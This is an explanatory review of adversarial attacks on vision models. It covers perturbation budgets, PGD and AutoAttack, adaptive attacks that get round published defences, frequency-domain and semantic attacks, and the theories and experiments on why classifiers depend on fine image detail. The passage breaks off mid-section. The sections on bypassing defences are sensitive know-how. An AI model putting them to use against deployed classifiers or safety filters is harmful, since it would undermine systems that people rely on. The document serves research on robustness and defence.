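# Frequency-domain and spatial semantic attacks on vision models

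## Image frequencies and the kinds of attack

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong while a person would still read it correctly. There are two broad ways to alter an image to fool a vision model. An attacker can change the fine texture by amounts too small to see, or make a noticeable change that few people would find odd, such as a slight rotation or a warmer tint. The term "adversarial example" comes from *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), which described imperceptible changes to test images that could arbitrarily switch a network's prediction.

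Much of the later research concerns spatial frequency, which is how quickly brightness or colour varies across an image. Smooth regions and broad shapes are low-frequency, while edges, fine texture and noise are high-frequency. Researchers disagree about how much high frequencies explain why vision models are so easy to fool.

### Classifiers, losses and gradients

A computer represents an image as a list of numbers. A picture from CIFAR-10, a standard test set of tiny colour photographs in ten classes, has 32 × 32 pixels, each with a red, a green and a blue value, for a total of 3,072 numbers. Image files usually store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and papers divide by 255 to get a range of 0 to 1, which is why they write budgets as fractions like "8/255".

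An image classifier takes this list, returns one score per class, and predicts the class with the highest score. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1, and a loss function measures how wrong the model is. The usual loss function, cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct class. The loss is about 0.11 when that probability is 0.9 and 4.6 when it is 0.01.

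An attack uses the gradient of the loss, as training does, but it changes the image to raise the loss instead of changing the model's weights to lower it. For a CIFAR-10 picture, this gradient is a list of 3,072 numbers, one for each pixel value, giving the rate at which the loss would change if that value increased slightly. Software computes the whole list in one backward pass through the network, so an attacker who has a copy of the model can get it with little computation.

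### Budgets

The perturbation is the difference between the altered image and the original, and the perturbation budget, ε, is the largest perturbation the attacker may make. *It Is All About Data* (Xiong, Tegegn and colleagues, 2023) lists the common measures of size: ℓ0 counts the values that changed, ℓ1 adds up the absolute changes, ℓ2 is the straight-line distance between the two images treated as lists of numbers, and ℓ∞ is the largest absolute change to a single value. Most work on images uses ℓ∞ or ℓ2.

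An ℓ∞ budget limits how far each value in the image can move, while an ℓ2 budget limits the overall size of the change, which the attacker can spread across the image or concentrate in one place. Under an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, every value may move by up to 8 steps out of 255. On CIFAR-10 a common ℓ2 budget is 0.5, enough to change one value by half its full range if nothing else changes. Moving all 3,072 values by 8/255, which the ℓ∞ budget permits, gives an ℓ2 size of about 1.74, more than three times that ℓ2 budget.

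The perturbation budget, ε, is a proxy for the requirement that a person still recognizes the image correctly. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) defines an adversarial example as an image with valid pixel values, within distance ε of the original, that the classifier assigns to the wrong class. The definition doesn't mention human perception. This matters little when ε is small, because changing pixel values by 3% doesn't make a person mistake a cat for a dog. When the changes are large and visible, researchers have to show separately that the image still has the same meaning.

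### PGD and AutoAttack

The simplest gradient attack takes one step. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) called it the fast gradient sign method in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. It computes the gradient of the loss, keeps only the sign of each entry, and moves every pixel value by ε in the direction that raises the loss.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps instead. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the ℓ∞ version as

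x(t+1) = Π [ x(t) + α · sign(∇L) ]

where x(t) is the image after t steps, ∇L the gradient of the loss with respect to that image, α the step size, and Π the projection, which returns the image to the allowed set. (The name is slightly off. The attack climbs the loss, so the "descent" is on the loss with its sign flipped.)

Suppose one pixel value is 100 on the 0–255 scale, and the attack has a budget of 8 and a step of 2. The attack first picks a random starting point inside the budget, perhaps 103. It then runs the classifier and computes the gradient. Raising this value would raise the loss, so the attack moves it to 105. All the other values have moved too, so the attack computes a new gradient, then moves the value to 107. The next step would reach 109, which is outside the budget, so the projection pulls the value back to 108. A second clip keeps every value between 0 and 255. If a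 later gradient has the opposite sign, the value moves back down. The ℓ2 version divides the gradient by its length instead of taking signs, and when the perturbation is longer than the budget allows, the projection shrinks all of it in proportion.

Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several test images. The final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers, so they conjectured that an attacker who uses only gradients will not do much better than PGD.

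That holds only as long as the gradient is informative. In an example from Croce and Hein, a classifier puts a probability very close to 1 on the correct class, so the gradient of the cross-entropy shrinks towards zero and ordinary computer arithmetic rounds it to exactly zero. PGD then has no direction to follow, and the model looks robust. One defended CIFAR-10 model kept 79.67% accuracy under their improved PGD with the cross-entropy loss, but only 40.22% under their full set of attacks.

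The full set is AutoAttack, and it has four parts:

- Auto-PGD on the cross-entropy loss. It sets its own step size, starting at 2ε and halving it whenever progress stalls.
- Auto-PGD on a loss built from a ratio of differences between class scores. Multiplying all the scores by a constant leaves the ratio unchanged, so an overconfident model cannot hide behind rounding. This version aims at nine wrong classes in turn.
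- FAB, which looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the decision.
- Square Attack, which uses no gradients at all and tries random changes, with up to 5,000 queries per image.

An image counts as broken if any one of AutoAttack's four attacks succeeds, so robust accuracy is the share of images that the model still classifies correctly under all four. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 deterministic models from published defence papers. For all but one, they got a lower robust accuracy than the papers had reported, and for 13 the gap was more than ten percentage points. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) still describes AutoAttack as a popular benchmark.

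Attack papers tend to report the attack success rate instead, which is the share of attacked images on which the attack achieves its goal. This rate and robust accuracy don't always add up to 100%. If a model classifies 80% of images correctly when they are clean and 40% under attack, its robust accuracy is 40%, but the attack success rate is 50% when measured only over the images the model classified correctly before the attack.

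PGD is also the basis of the most common defence, adversarial training, in which a model is trained on adversarial examples made against it, with their correct labels. Mądry and colleagues expressed this as a nested problem. The inner part searches for the perturbation that maximises the loss on each image, and the outer part adjusts the weights to minimise the resulting loss. Joint adversarial training uses examples from several kinds of attack at once.

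### What the attacker knows

A white-box attack assumes full access to the target model. PGD is white-box because it needs the model's gradients. A black-box attacker can at most send images to the model and see its answers. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, also lists grey-box attacks, in which the attacker knows, for example, the architecture but not the weights.

Transfer attacks don't require access to the target model's internals. The attacker trains or downloads a substitute model, runs a white-box attack on it, and submits the resulting images to the target. These images fool the target surprisingly often. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* already found that adversarial examples made for one network also caused errors in networks with different settings, and even in networks trained on a different set of images.

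White-box results describe a worst case, and few criminals seem to use gradients. In a study cited by NIST, researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 images that a commercial phishing-page detector had marked as uncertain. The attackers had mostly used cropping, masking or blurring.

Testing a defence requires adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence. Suppose a defence blurs every image before classification. A fixed attack computes its perturbation using the classifier alone, so the blur may remove it. An adaptive attack includes the blur when computing gradients, which lets it find a perturbation that survives blurring. Defences have a poor record against adaptive attacks. NIST reports that one group used them to circumvent 13 published defences, and another group bypassed ten methods for detecting adversarial examples.

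### Frequency, amplitude and phase

An ℓp budget limits the size of a perturbation but not how its changes are arranged across the image. Shuffling the changes among the pixels leaves their ℓ∞ and ℓ2 norms the same. Spatial frequency describes the arrangement, which shuffling destroys.

The standard tool is the Fourier transform, which Fleet and Jepson (2005), in *Notes on Fourier Analysis*, describe as splitting a signal into a weighted sum of sinusoids, or regular waves. In an image, each wave is a pattern of light and dark stripes with a certain spacing and direction. Each wave has an amplitude, which is its strength, and a phase, which is how far its stripes are shifted. The transform loses no information, so a computer can rebuild the image exactly from all the amplitudes and phases.

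Phase affects what an image looks like more than amplitude does. Lecture slides from Brown University (2020) combine the phases of a zebra photograph with the amplitudes of a cheetah photograph, and vice versa. Each result looks like the animal that supplied the phases. Natural images all have fairly similar amplitudes, strong at low frequencies and falling off towards high ones, so amplitude does less to distinguish one image from another.

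The discrete transform is roughly a rotation of coordinates, so it preserves ℓ2 size up to a fixed scaling. An attacker can therefore divide an ℓ2 budget among frequencies as easily as among pixels. The transform does not preserve ℓ∞ size in this way, so an ℓ∞ budget cannot be divided among frequencies as easily.

Attacks in the literature also use two other transforms. The cosine transform uses only cosine waves and gives real numbers instead of amplitude-phase pairs. JPEG compression applies it to blocks of 8 × 8 pixels and stores the high frequencies more coarsely, which is why JPEG has been used as a defence. Wavelet transforms record location as well as frequency. A wavelet is a short ripple at one spot, so it can show where the fine detail is, whereas a Fourier wave runs across the entire image. The simplest wavelet transform, the Haar transform, replaces each pair of neighbouring pixels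 with their average and their difference, then repeats this on the averages to reach coarser scales.

A filter changes the strength of some frequencies relative to others. A low-pass filter keeps the low frequencies and weakens the high ones. The ideal version, described in DSPRelated's *The Simplest Lowpass Filter*, multiplies frequencies below a cut-off by 1 and those above it by 0. Blurring is a low-pass filter that weakens high frequencies gradually. A high-pass filter does the opposite of a low-pass filter, and subtracting the blurred image from the original is an easy way to build one.

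### Eight grey pixels

Suppose a row of eight pixels is all mid-grey, at 128 on the 0–255 scale. One attacker adds a pattern that alternates between +8 and −8. Another instead adds +8 to every pixel. Each altered row then goes through two simple filters separately. One averages each pixel with its right-hand neighbour, and the other subtracts the neighbour from the pixel.

| Row | Pixel values | Averages of neighbours | Differences of neighbours |
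|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 128, 128, 128, 128, 128, 128, 128, 128 | 128 throughout | 0 throughout |
| Alternating change | 136, 120, 136, 120, 136, 120, 136, 120 | 128 throughout | 16, −16, 16, −16, 16, −16, 16 |
| Uniform change | 136, 136, 136, 136, 136, 136, 136, 136 | 136 throughout | 0 throughout |

Averaging, a low-pass filter, erases the alternating change and leaves the uniform one untouched. Subtracting, a high-pass filter, erases the uniform change and doubles the alternating one. Both changes have an ℓ∞ size of 8/255 and an ℓ2 size of about 0.089, so any budget in either norm that allows one also allows the other.

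In Fourier terms, the alternating pattern completes four cycles in eight pixels, the highest frequency the row can hold, while the uniform change has frequency zero. Starting the pattern with −8 instead of +8 shifts its phase by half a cycle but doesn't change its amplitude.

Most patterns lie in between. If the changes are +8, +8, −8, −8, repeated once, the averages of adjacent changes are 8, 0, −8, 0, 8, 0, −8. The filter weakens the pattern without removing it, so an attacker who expects a blur can target these middle frequencies.

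### Pixel-space, frequency and semantic attacks

A pixel-space attack changes pixel values directly, within a perturbation budget. PGD and all four attacks in AutoAttack are of this kind. They do not target particular frequencies, so the optimization determines which ones change.

A frequency attack chooses or limits its changes by spatial frequency. *Frame the adversary* (Kouni, Perrakis and colleagues, 2026) gives the general recipe that most of these attacks share. The attack transforms the current image with a Fourier, cosine or wavelet transform, applies a mask that keeps or reweights some frequencies, and transforms the result back. It then runs the classifier and computes the gradient through the whole chain. The rest is PGD, with the same step and usually the same ℓ∞ or ℓ2 projection. In the ℓ∞ case, an attack with a low-frequency mask can still leave some high-frequency residue in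 the final image, because taking the sign of a smooth gradient yields flat blocks with hard edges, which contain high frequencies.

A semantic attack changes an image's geometry, colour or content in a way meant to preserve its meaning, normally without a tight ℓp budget. Examples in *TaFD* (Xie, He and Fang, 2026) include rotations, smooth warps, hue shifts and edits made through a generative model. Geometric attacks, which move pixels rather than recolour them, show why ℓp budgets suit semantic attacks badly. Shifting an image sideways by one pixel can change a value at a sharp black-and-white edge from 0 to 255. That is almost 32 times a budget of 8/255, yet hardly anyone would see the change.

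The word "spatial" has two meanings in this literature. In many papers, including that of Kouni and colleagues, a "spatial" attack works on pixel values rather than frequencies. In others, it is a geometric attack. Xie and colleagues use the word in both senses, for rotations and warps in their survey of attacks and for the pixel domain in a figure. The terms "pixel-space" and "geometric" avoid this ambiguity. "Texture" is also ambiguous. It usually means fine repeated surface detail, but in work on physical objects it means any pattern printed on a surface.

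The three families also overlap, since every change to an image has a spectrum. Xie and colleagues found that ℓp-bounded perturbations concentrate their energy at higher frequencies and that a colour attack produced broad low-frequency shifts. These patterns are tendencies of the attacks they ran and do not follow from the definitions. For example, the uniform +8 in the row of grey pixels is a pixel-space perturbation allowed under an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. It is also what a frequency attack restricted to frequency zero would produce, and it is a semantic attack as well because viewers see it as a small change in brightness.

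## Theory: why small changes to fine detail can change a prediction

PGD follows the gradient of the loss, so it changes fine detail only if the gradient is strong there. Researchers can explain fairly completely why a tiny change can affect the loss so much. They are less sure why the most damaging changes so often consist of fine detail, and some recent results suggest that they don't have to.

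### How far a small budget can raise the loss

Add a small perturbation δ to an image x, and write g for the gradient of the loss at x. To a first approximation, the loss changes by the sum, over all d pixel values, of each value's change times its gradient:

L(x + δ) − L(x) ≈ g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + g_dδ_d

Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, show that the largest rise within a budget ε is about ε times the dual norm of g. The dual norm is the largest value the sum can reach for a perturbation of size 1, so it depends on how the budget measures size:

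- Under an ℓ∞ budget, the best attack is the single step of the fast gradient sign method. The rise is ε times the sum of the absolute gradients.
- Under an ℓ2 budget, the best perturbation is a scaled copy of the gradient, so most of the change goes where the gradient is large. The rise is ε times the gradient's length.
- Under an ℓ1 budget, the attack spends everything on the value with the largest gradient.

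Suppose each of the 3,072 gradient entries for a CIFAR-10 picture has size 0.05, with pixel values on the 0 to 1 scale. At ε = 8/255, changing one value moves the loss by 0.0016. If every change raises the loss, together they raise it by 4.8, enough to reduce the probability of the correct class from 90% to below 1%. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and typically move the loss by about 0.09.

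The first-order approximation is exact only for infinitesimal changes. For perturbations of realistic size, the curvature of the loss could matter more than its slope, but the first-order term dominated in experiments by Simon-Gabriel and colleagues.

They also proved that the problem grows with image size, at least before training. Standard initialisation gives each weight a typical size of 1/√d, where d is the number of inputs, to keep a neuron's output in the same range however many inputs it has. An ℓ∞ attack adds up d terms of this size, so its effect grows like √d. A 224 × 224 colour image has 49 times as many values as a CIFAR-10 image, so the same ε should have seven times the effect. In their experiments, the growth persisted after training and faded only under strong regularisation, which penalises large gradients.

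The dual-norm argument holds for any differentiable model, including transformers. The √d proof covers feedforward networks, including convolutional ones, with a standard activation function. Neither involves frequency, because shuffling the pixels and the model's input weights in the same way would leave the sums unchanged.

### Switching to frequencies changes nothing by itself

A suitably scaled Fourier or cosine transform D is orthonormal, so it preserves both angles and ℓ2 size. If the attacker chooses frequency coefficients z = Dδ instead of pixel changes δ, the first-order change in the loss stays the same, because g·δ = (Dg)·z. The best coefficients are a scaled copy of Dg, and transforming them back gives a scaled copy of g, which is the perturbation the pixel-space attack finds. The same is true at every step of ℓ2 PGD, so pixel-space and frequency-space runs from the same starting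 point end at the same image.

The frequency attacks that Kouni and colleagues describe as PGD through an orthogonal transform can therefore differ from ordinary ℓ2 PGD only by using a mask, an extra constraint or a different norm. If a mask restricts the attack to a frequency band that holds a share p of the gradient's squared length, the largest possible rise in the loss falls to √p of the unrestricted rise. If 90% of the squared length is at high frequencies, for example, a high-frequency attack keeps 95% of the rise, while a low-frequency attack keeps 32% and needs about three times the budget to match it.

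*Contrastive Spectral Rectification* (2026), a defence paper, derives a related result for CLIP, a model that matches images with captions. Using a linear approximation of the image encoder, it shows that restricting an attack to low frequencies works against the direction that raises the loss. The derivation starts from the measured bias of the encoder's gradients towards high frequencies. It gives a reason why low-frequency attacks are inefficient, but does not explain the bias.

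Changing the norm gives a different attack. Faghri, Gowal and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging the Gap Between Adversarial Robustness and Optimization Bias*, capped the amplitude of every Fourier wave at ε. Against a standard CIFAR-10 model, high-frequency perturbations succeeded at 8/255, but low-frequency ones failed until the cap rose to 50/255. Part of that gap may arise because capping each wave allows less total change in a band with fewer waves, and on a 32 × 32 picture the waves of up to four cycles make up only about 5% of the total. The same paper cites a contrary finding that classifiers had larger margins (the distance to the decision boundary) at high frequencies than at low ones.

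### Natural images are faint at high frequencies

In a typical natural photograph, the amplitude of a wave falls roughly as 1/f, where f is the number of cycles across the image. If the one-cycle wave has an amplitude of 64 grey levels, the 64-cycle wave has an amplitude of about 1. An attack that changes each amplitude by one grey level alters the one-cycle wave by about 1.6%, but it can double the 64-cycle wave or erase it.

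Doubling the amplitude of 64-cycle waves will not change the prediction of a model that is insensitive to them, because the first-order formula contains the model's gradient and not the image's amplitudes. The argument must also assume that the model amplifies faint detail enough to affect the prediction.

A simple statistical model shows when this would happen. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) analyses two Gaussian classes with opposite means and the same covariance. The most accurate classifier is linear. If the inputs are uncorrelated, it weights each one in proportion to μ/σ², its mean divided by its variance. Suppose the inputs are Fourier waves, and the 64-cycle wave distinguishes the classes as well as the one-cycle wave does. Its mean and standard deviation are both 64 times smaller, so its variance is 4,096 times smaller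 and its weight is 64 times larger. The gradient for the 64-cycle wave is therefore also 64 times larger, and an ℓ2 attack will change that wave 64 times as much as the one-cycle wave.

A trained network need not behave like this ideal classifier, and fine detail may distinguish the classes less well than broad shapes do. Faint fine detail is a weakness only in a model that relies on it. *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification* (2025) studies linear classifiers on data whose variance falls off as a power law. It considers directions of variance instead of image frequencies, but in natural images the low-variance directions are mostly fine detail. A classifier with stray weight on low-variance directions was more vulnerable than one with stray weight on high-variance directions. However, when the correct label depended on the highest-variance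 direction, a steeper fall-off made attacks less likely to succeed against both classifiers.

Some models seem to rely more on the frequencies where images vary most, the opposite of what the Gaussian calculation predicts. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) found that in two convolutional networks and a vision transformer, sensitivity to each frequency band correlated with how much clean images vary in that band. Clean images vary most at low frequencies, so the paper's attack concentrates there.

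### Predictive but fragile features

The main claim of Ilyas and colleagues extends beyond their Gaussian example to features in general. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean zero and variance one. With two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label, meaning that the average of y·f(x) is positive. It is robust if that average stays positive when an attacker applies the worst permitted perturbation to each image. A useful feature that fails this test is non-robust. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so a network will learn a faint pattern in fur as readily as the shape of an ear if both predict "cat".

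Their best-known experiment tests whether adversarial perturbations contain such features. They took a training image, say of a dog, perturbed it slightly until a standard model classified it as a cat, and labelled the result "cat". They did this to the whole training set, so almost every label looked wrong to a person. Then they trained a new network on these images and tested it on ordinary images with their correct labels.

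The new network got 63.3% right on CIFAR-10 when the target classes were random. Guessing would give 10%, and a network trained on the original data got 95.3%. In a harder version, each class had its own fixed wrong target, so the visible content consistently pointed to the wrong answer. The network still got 43.7% right. The perturbations must have contained real information about the target classes, since the network could not have learned to recognise them from anything else in the images.

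The theory also explains transfer attacks, because two models trained on similar data will tend to learn the same non-robust features. It depends on the data and not on convolutions, so it also applies to transformers. But it doesn't predict the frequency of these features, because a non-robust feature could be a fine texture or a faint tint across the whole picture.

This explanation also does not cover every adversarial example, as Ilyas and colleagues acknowledged. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) attacked a ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, and tested the resulting images on four copies trained from different random starting points. A perturbation that adds a real feature of the data should also affect the copies, so one that barely affects them exploits a quirk of a single network, which the researchers call a bug.

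| Budget | Successful attacks that barely moved the copies |
|---|---|
| 1/255 | 64.3% |
| 3/255 | 39.6% |
| 5/255 | 14.5% |
| 8/255 | 0.2% |

The theory of Ilyas and colleagues fits nearly all of these attacks at the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255, but only a minority at 1/255. Bugs are also easy to undo. When Crawford and colleagues built perturbations not to transfer, ordinary flips, crops, small rotations and colour changes restored the correct label about 86% of the time, compared with 4.5% for plain PGD examples.

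### Local convolutions

*Local Convolutions Cause an Implicit Bias towards High Frequency Adversarial Examples* (Ortega Caro, Ju and colleagues, 2020) attributes the preference for fine detail to architecture. A convolutional layer slides a small filter, or kernel, across the image and applies the same weights at every position. Many settings of a network's weights fit the training data equally well, but training tends to reach some of them rather than others. This tendency is called implicit bias, and it depends partly on the architecture.

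A 2018 theorem by Suriya Gunasekar and colleagues describes how training shapes linear networks, which have no activation functions. With fully connected layers, training leads to weights with the smallest ℓ2 norm. With convolutional kernels as wide as the image, it favours weights that use few frequencies, whether low or high. Faghri and colleagues used the theorem to prove that two-layer versions of these convolutional networks are as robust as a linear model can be to perturbations of any frequency whose Fourier amplitudes are capped.

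The argument extends to high frequencies because real networks use small kernels. A filter has to average over a wide area to isolate low frequencies, which a filter three pixels across cannot do. This is a form of the Fourier uncertainty principle, by which a pattern confined to a small region must spread over many frequencies.

The experiments fit the idea well. Caro, Ju and colleagues (2024), in *Translational symmetry in convolutions with localized kernels causes an implicit bias*, the journal version of the work, trained networks with kernels from 3 to 32 pixels wide. Smaller kernels led to a larger share of high-frequency energy in the learned weights, especially in deeper networks. Sharing weights across positions also mattered, since networks with small kernels but separate weights at each position showed much less of this bias toward high frequencies.

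In another test, every CIFAR-10 image contained a hidden class-specific signal in one frequency band. Linear networks scored about 40% without the signal, and all reached 100% when it was at low frequencies. When it was at high frequencies, a deep network with small shared kernels scored 98.5%, the same design with full-width kernels scored 41.0%, and the one with separate weights scored 54.7%.

The supporting theorem is weaker than these results. It covers only linear networks, and its proof has a gap. The proof bounds the low-frequency share of a stack of filters by the product of the individual filters' shares, but it doesn't adjust for the change in total energy when filters combine. A filter that averages each pixel with its neighbour is a counterexample. It has about 82% of its energy in the lower half of the frequency range. Applied twice, it has about 92%, but the bound would allow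 at most 67%. A network of small kernels can therefore be low-pass, and the evidence that trained networks are not is experimental.

Vision transformers are a good test because they do not rely on local convolutions throughout. They cut an image into patches and use attention to combine information from across the picture, although the step that reads in the patches is still equivalent to a convolution. On CIFAR-10, Ortega Caro and colleagues found that perturbations against transformers had more low-frequency energy than those against a convolutional network of similar accuracy. Giving each patch its own weights lowered the perturbations' frequencies further. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the researchers again found the highest-frequency perturbations in purely convolutional models. Hybrid models fell between these and transformers.

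Local convolutions help explain which frequencies an attack uses, but removing them did not make the models harder to fool. PGD at 8/255 still succeeded on 99.7% to 100% of images against each of the CIFAR-10 transformers. The explanation also assumes that fine detail is useful for the task, since the bias did not appear on MNIST's handwritten digits.

### Spectral bias

Discussions of frequency often mention "spectral bias", the tendency of neural networks to learn slowly varying functions first. Zhang, Luo and colleagues summarise the evidence in *A Fourier Perspective of Feature Extraction and Adversarial Robustness* as networks learning lower frequencies first and higher ones slowly. Frequency here means how quickly the model's output varies as the whole image changes, which is different from the frequency of detail within an image.

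The row of eight grey pixels shows the difference. Suppose a model's score is the first pixel minus the second, plus the third, minus the fourth, and so on. An alternating change of +8 and −8 moves the score by 64, while adding 8 to every pixel leaves it unchanged. The model responds to the highest image frequency the row can hold, but its score is a linear function, which changes at a steady rate. Another model could depend only on average brightness, which is image frequency zero, and still be a quickly varying function if its answer switched ten times between black and white.

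Spectral bias therefore doesn't imply that a network should be safe from low-frequency attacks or vulnerable to high-frequency ones. Ortega Caro and colleagues found that as a ResNet-18 trained, the perturbations that fooled it moved from low to high image frequencies and became smaller. Spectral bias is at most an analogy for this shift in frequency. The decrease in size fits the dual-norm argument, since larger gradients let a smaller change do the same damage. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues likewise found that the last few points of test accuracy required much larger gradients.

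*Geometric origin of adversarial vulnerability in deep learning* (2025) examines another kind of spectrum, ranking the directions of variation inside a network's hidden layers by their variance. In normally trained networks, the variance falls off slowly from one direction to the next, which the paper links to weak robustness. These directions are combinations of learned features, so the result doesn't show which image frequencies an attacker should use.

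### Geometry and low-frequency attacks

In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) propose a theory that does not involve frequency. They consider the set of all possible images that a network assigns to a class with more than 90% confidence, and estimate how many independent directions it extends in. For a standard CIFAR-10 network, the set extended in about 3,060 of the 3,072 available directions, while real photographs of a class varied in only about 10 to 20. If the "cat" region extends in almost every direction, any picture of a dog is probably close to it.

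The result also held for a CLIP model built on a vision transformer. Its regions covered more than 135,000 of 150,528 dimensions, and the number was about the same for a prompt of random letters as for a real description. Across 18 networks, those with lower-dimensional regions were more robust.

The dimension counts partly reflect how little the noise had to change, because each sampled image began as random noise, which varies in every direction. The simplified geometric model also puts a random point about 7 units from a full-dimensional region in ℓ2 distance, while an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 allows at most 1.74. The model shows why high dimension brings classes closer together, but it overstates how large a change an attacker needs.

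A theory that ignores frequency has the advantage of allowing for effective low-frequency attacks. *Latent Transfer Attack* (2026) searches for perturbations in the compressed representation of a generative image model and then decodes them into pixels. The decoder tends to produce smooth patterns, so the perturbations contain relatively little high-frequency energy, yet they transfer strongly between architectures. Fragile features shared across models could explain this transfer, but a weakness specific to small kernels could not. *Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026) ran PGD at 8/255 against vision-language models, which answer questions about images. The high-frequency attack succeeded 82% of the time, and the low-frequency and unrestricted attacks were also highly effective.

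## Controlled experiments: which frequencies models rely on

Theory does not settle which frequencies a trained model uses, so researchers remove or scramble part of an image's spectrum, or confine a perturbation to one part of it, and measure how often the model's answer changes. The early experiments, almost all on convolutional networks, suggested that models depend on fine detail that people barely notice. In later experiments, the frequencies a model relied on varied with the dataset and the architecture, and steering a network towards lower frequencies did little to protect it.

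### Shape and texture

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) tests whether networks recognise objects by shape or texture. Networks did much worse than people on silhouettes and edge drawings, but perhaps only because they had never seen such images in training. The researchers therefore made natural-looking images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. They did this with style transfer, which repaints one picture with the surface appearance of another. People and four networks trained on ImageNet then sorted 1,280 of these images into 16 categories.

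When people named either the shape or the texture, they chose the shape 95.9% of the time. The networks chose the shape 17.2% (VGG-16) to 42.9% (AlexNet) of the time.

Part of the reason is that texture is enough to do well on ImageNet. A network limited to patches of 9 × 9 pixels still ranked the right class in its top five for 70.0% of images. Geirhos and colleagues repainted all of ImageNet in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the class. The patch network's top-five accuracy was only 10.0% when it was trained and tested on these images. A ResNet-50 trained on them classified by shape rather than texture 81% of the time, compared with 22% for one trained on the original images.

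The distinction between texture and shape differs from the one between high and low frequencies. Geirhos and colleagues define a texture as a region whose statistics are the same throughout, so even a crowd of large bottles counts as a texture. Shapes have sharp outlines, which contain high frequencies. The shape-biased network performed better than the ordinary one under almost every distortion they tried, including noise and changes in contrast, but it did worse on blurred images. It had stopped relying on texture but had not learned to classify images from low frequencies alone. These distortions were not attacks, so the results do not show that shape bias protects a network from PGD.

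### Predictions from high frequencies alone

In *High-frequency Component Helps Explain the Generalization of Convolutional Neural Networks*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2019) split CIFAR-10 images into a low-frequency part, with waves of up to 12 cycles across the image, and a high-frequency part with the rest. They showed eight test images that a ResNet-18 classified correctly from the high part, which is almost invisible to a person, but wrongly from the low part, which looks much like the original. They proposed that networks learn high-frequency patterns that people can't see, and that adversarial examples can exploit these patterns.

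The eight images show that this can happen, but not how often. For a broader measure, Wang and colleagues trained networks on only one part of each image and tested them on complete images:

| Cut-off (cycles per image) | Accuracy after training on the low part | Accuracy after training on the high part |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 61.7% | 20.0% |
| 8 | 71.5% | 9.2% |
| 12 | 75.2% | 10.0% |
| 16 | 77.1% | 12.8% |

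Guessing would give 10%, so the high part looks nearly useless here, but the test puts it at a disadvantage because the network is trained on faint residue and then tested on complete images dominated by low frequencies. In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) filtered the training and test images in the same way. Their networks got over 50% right on ImageNet's 1,000 classes from high frequencies that are nearly invisible, and over 30% from low-pass images that look like blobs of colour. Fine detail therefore carries information about the class, but a network trained on complete images need not depend on it.

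Wang and colleagues also argued from their examples that a network can't be both accurate and robust on an image if it classifies the image correctly but misclassifies its low-frequency part. An attacker could fool such a network by deleting the high-frequency part. This holds only if the attacker's budget is large enough to allow the deletion. Smoothing a sharp edge can change some pixels by far more than 8 levels out of 255, so the argument may not apply at the usual budgets.

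### Fourier heat maps

Yin and colleagues also mapped a network's sensitivity one frequency at a time. They added a single Fourier wave of fixed ℓ2 size to test images, recorded the error rate, and repeated this for other waves. Plotting the error rates by frequency and direction gives a "Fourier heat map". The waves were not adversarial, since the researchers picked each wave's sign at random and did not use gradients. On CIFAR-10, the waves had an ℓ2 size of 4, far above the common attack budget of 0.5.

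Yin and colleagues found that a standard CIFAR-10 network made many errors when noise was added at all but the lowest frequencies. Adversarial training and training on images with added random noise both made networks much more robust to high-frequency noise but less robust to noise at the very lowest frequencies. When the noise was confined to a small band around frequency zero, the standard network made less than half as many errors as either of the other networks.

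The same trade-off appeared with more realistic corruptions. Adversarial training raised accuracy on images seen through simulated frosted glass from 56.8% to 80.2%, but lowered accuracy in simulated fog, a mostly low-frequency change, from 90.0% to 72.6%. It also changed the PGD perturbations, which spread evenly over the spectrum against the standard network but concentrated at low frequencies against the adversarially trained one.

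Reports that attacks mostly change high frequencies differ from the finding of an even spread largely because of how they measure change. *Towards Frequency-Based Explanation for Robust CNN* (2020) found that attacks on 200 CIFAR-10 images mostly changed the middle and high frequencies, but it measured each change relative to the image's own content. Natural images have little high-frequency content, so even a perturbation spread evenly across frequencies looks high-frequency on this measure.

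Another experiment by Yin and colleagues showed that a corruption's frequencies do not fully describe it. They trained a network on random noise whose average strength at each frequency matched that of fog. The network became more robust to low-frequency waves, but its accuracy in the densest fog fell from 74.3% to 46.3%. They suggested that networks can easily learn to ignore high frequencies but not low ones, because low frequencies make up most of a natural image.

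### Differences between datasets

Much of this evidence comes from CIFAR-10, and Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues argued in *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness* (2021) that it had misled the field. They ran the same tests on CIFAR-10, ImageNet and TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. They used the cosine transform to divide the spectrum into 64 frequencies and made a version of PGD that attacks one frequency at a time by masking the gradient.

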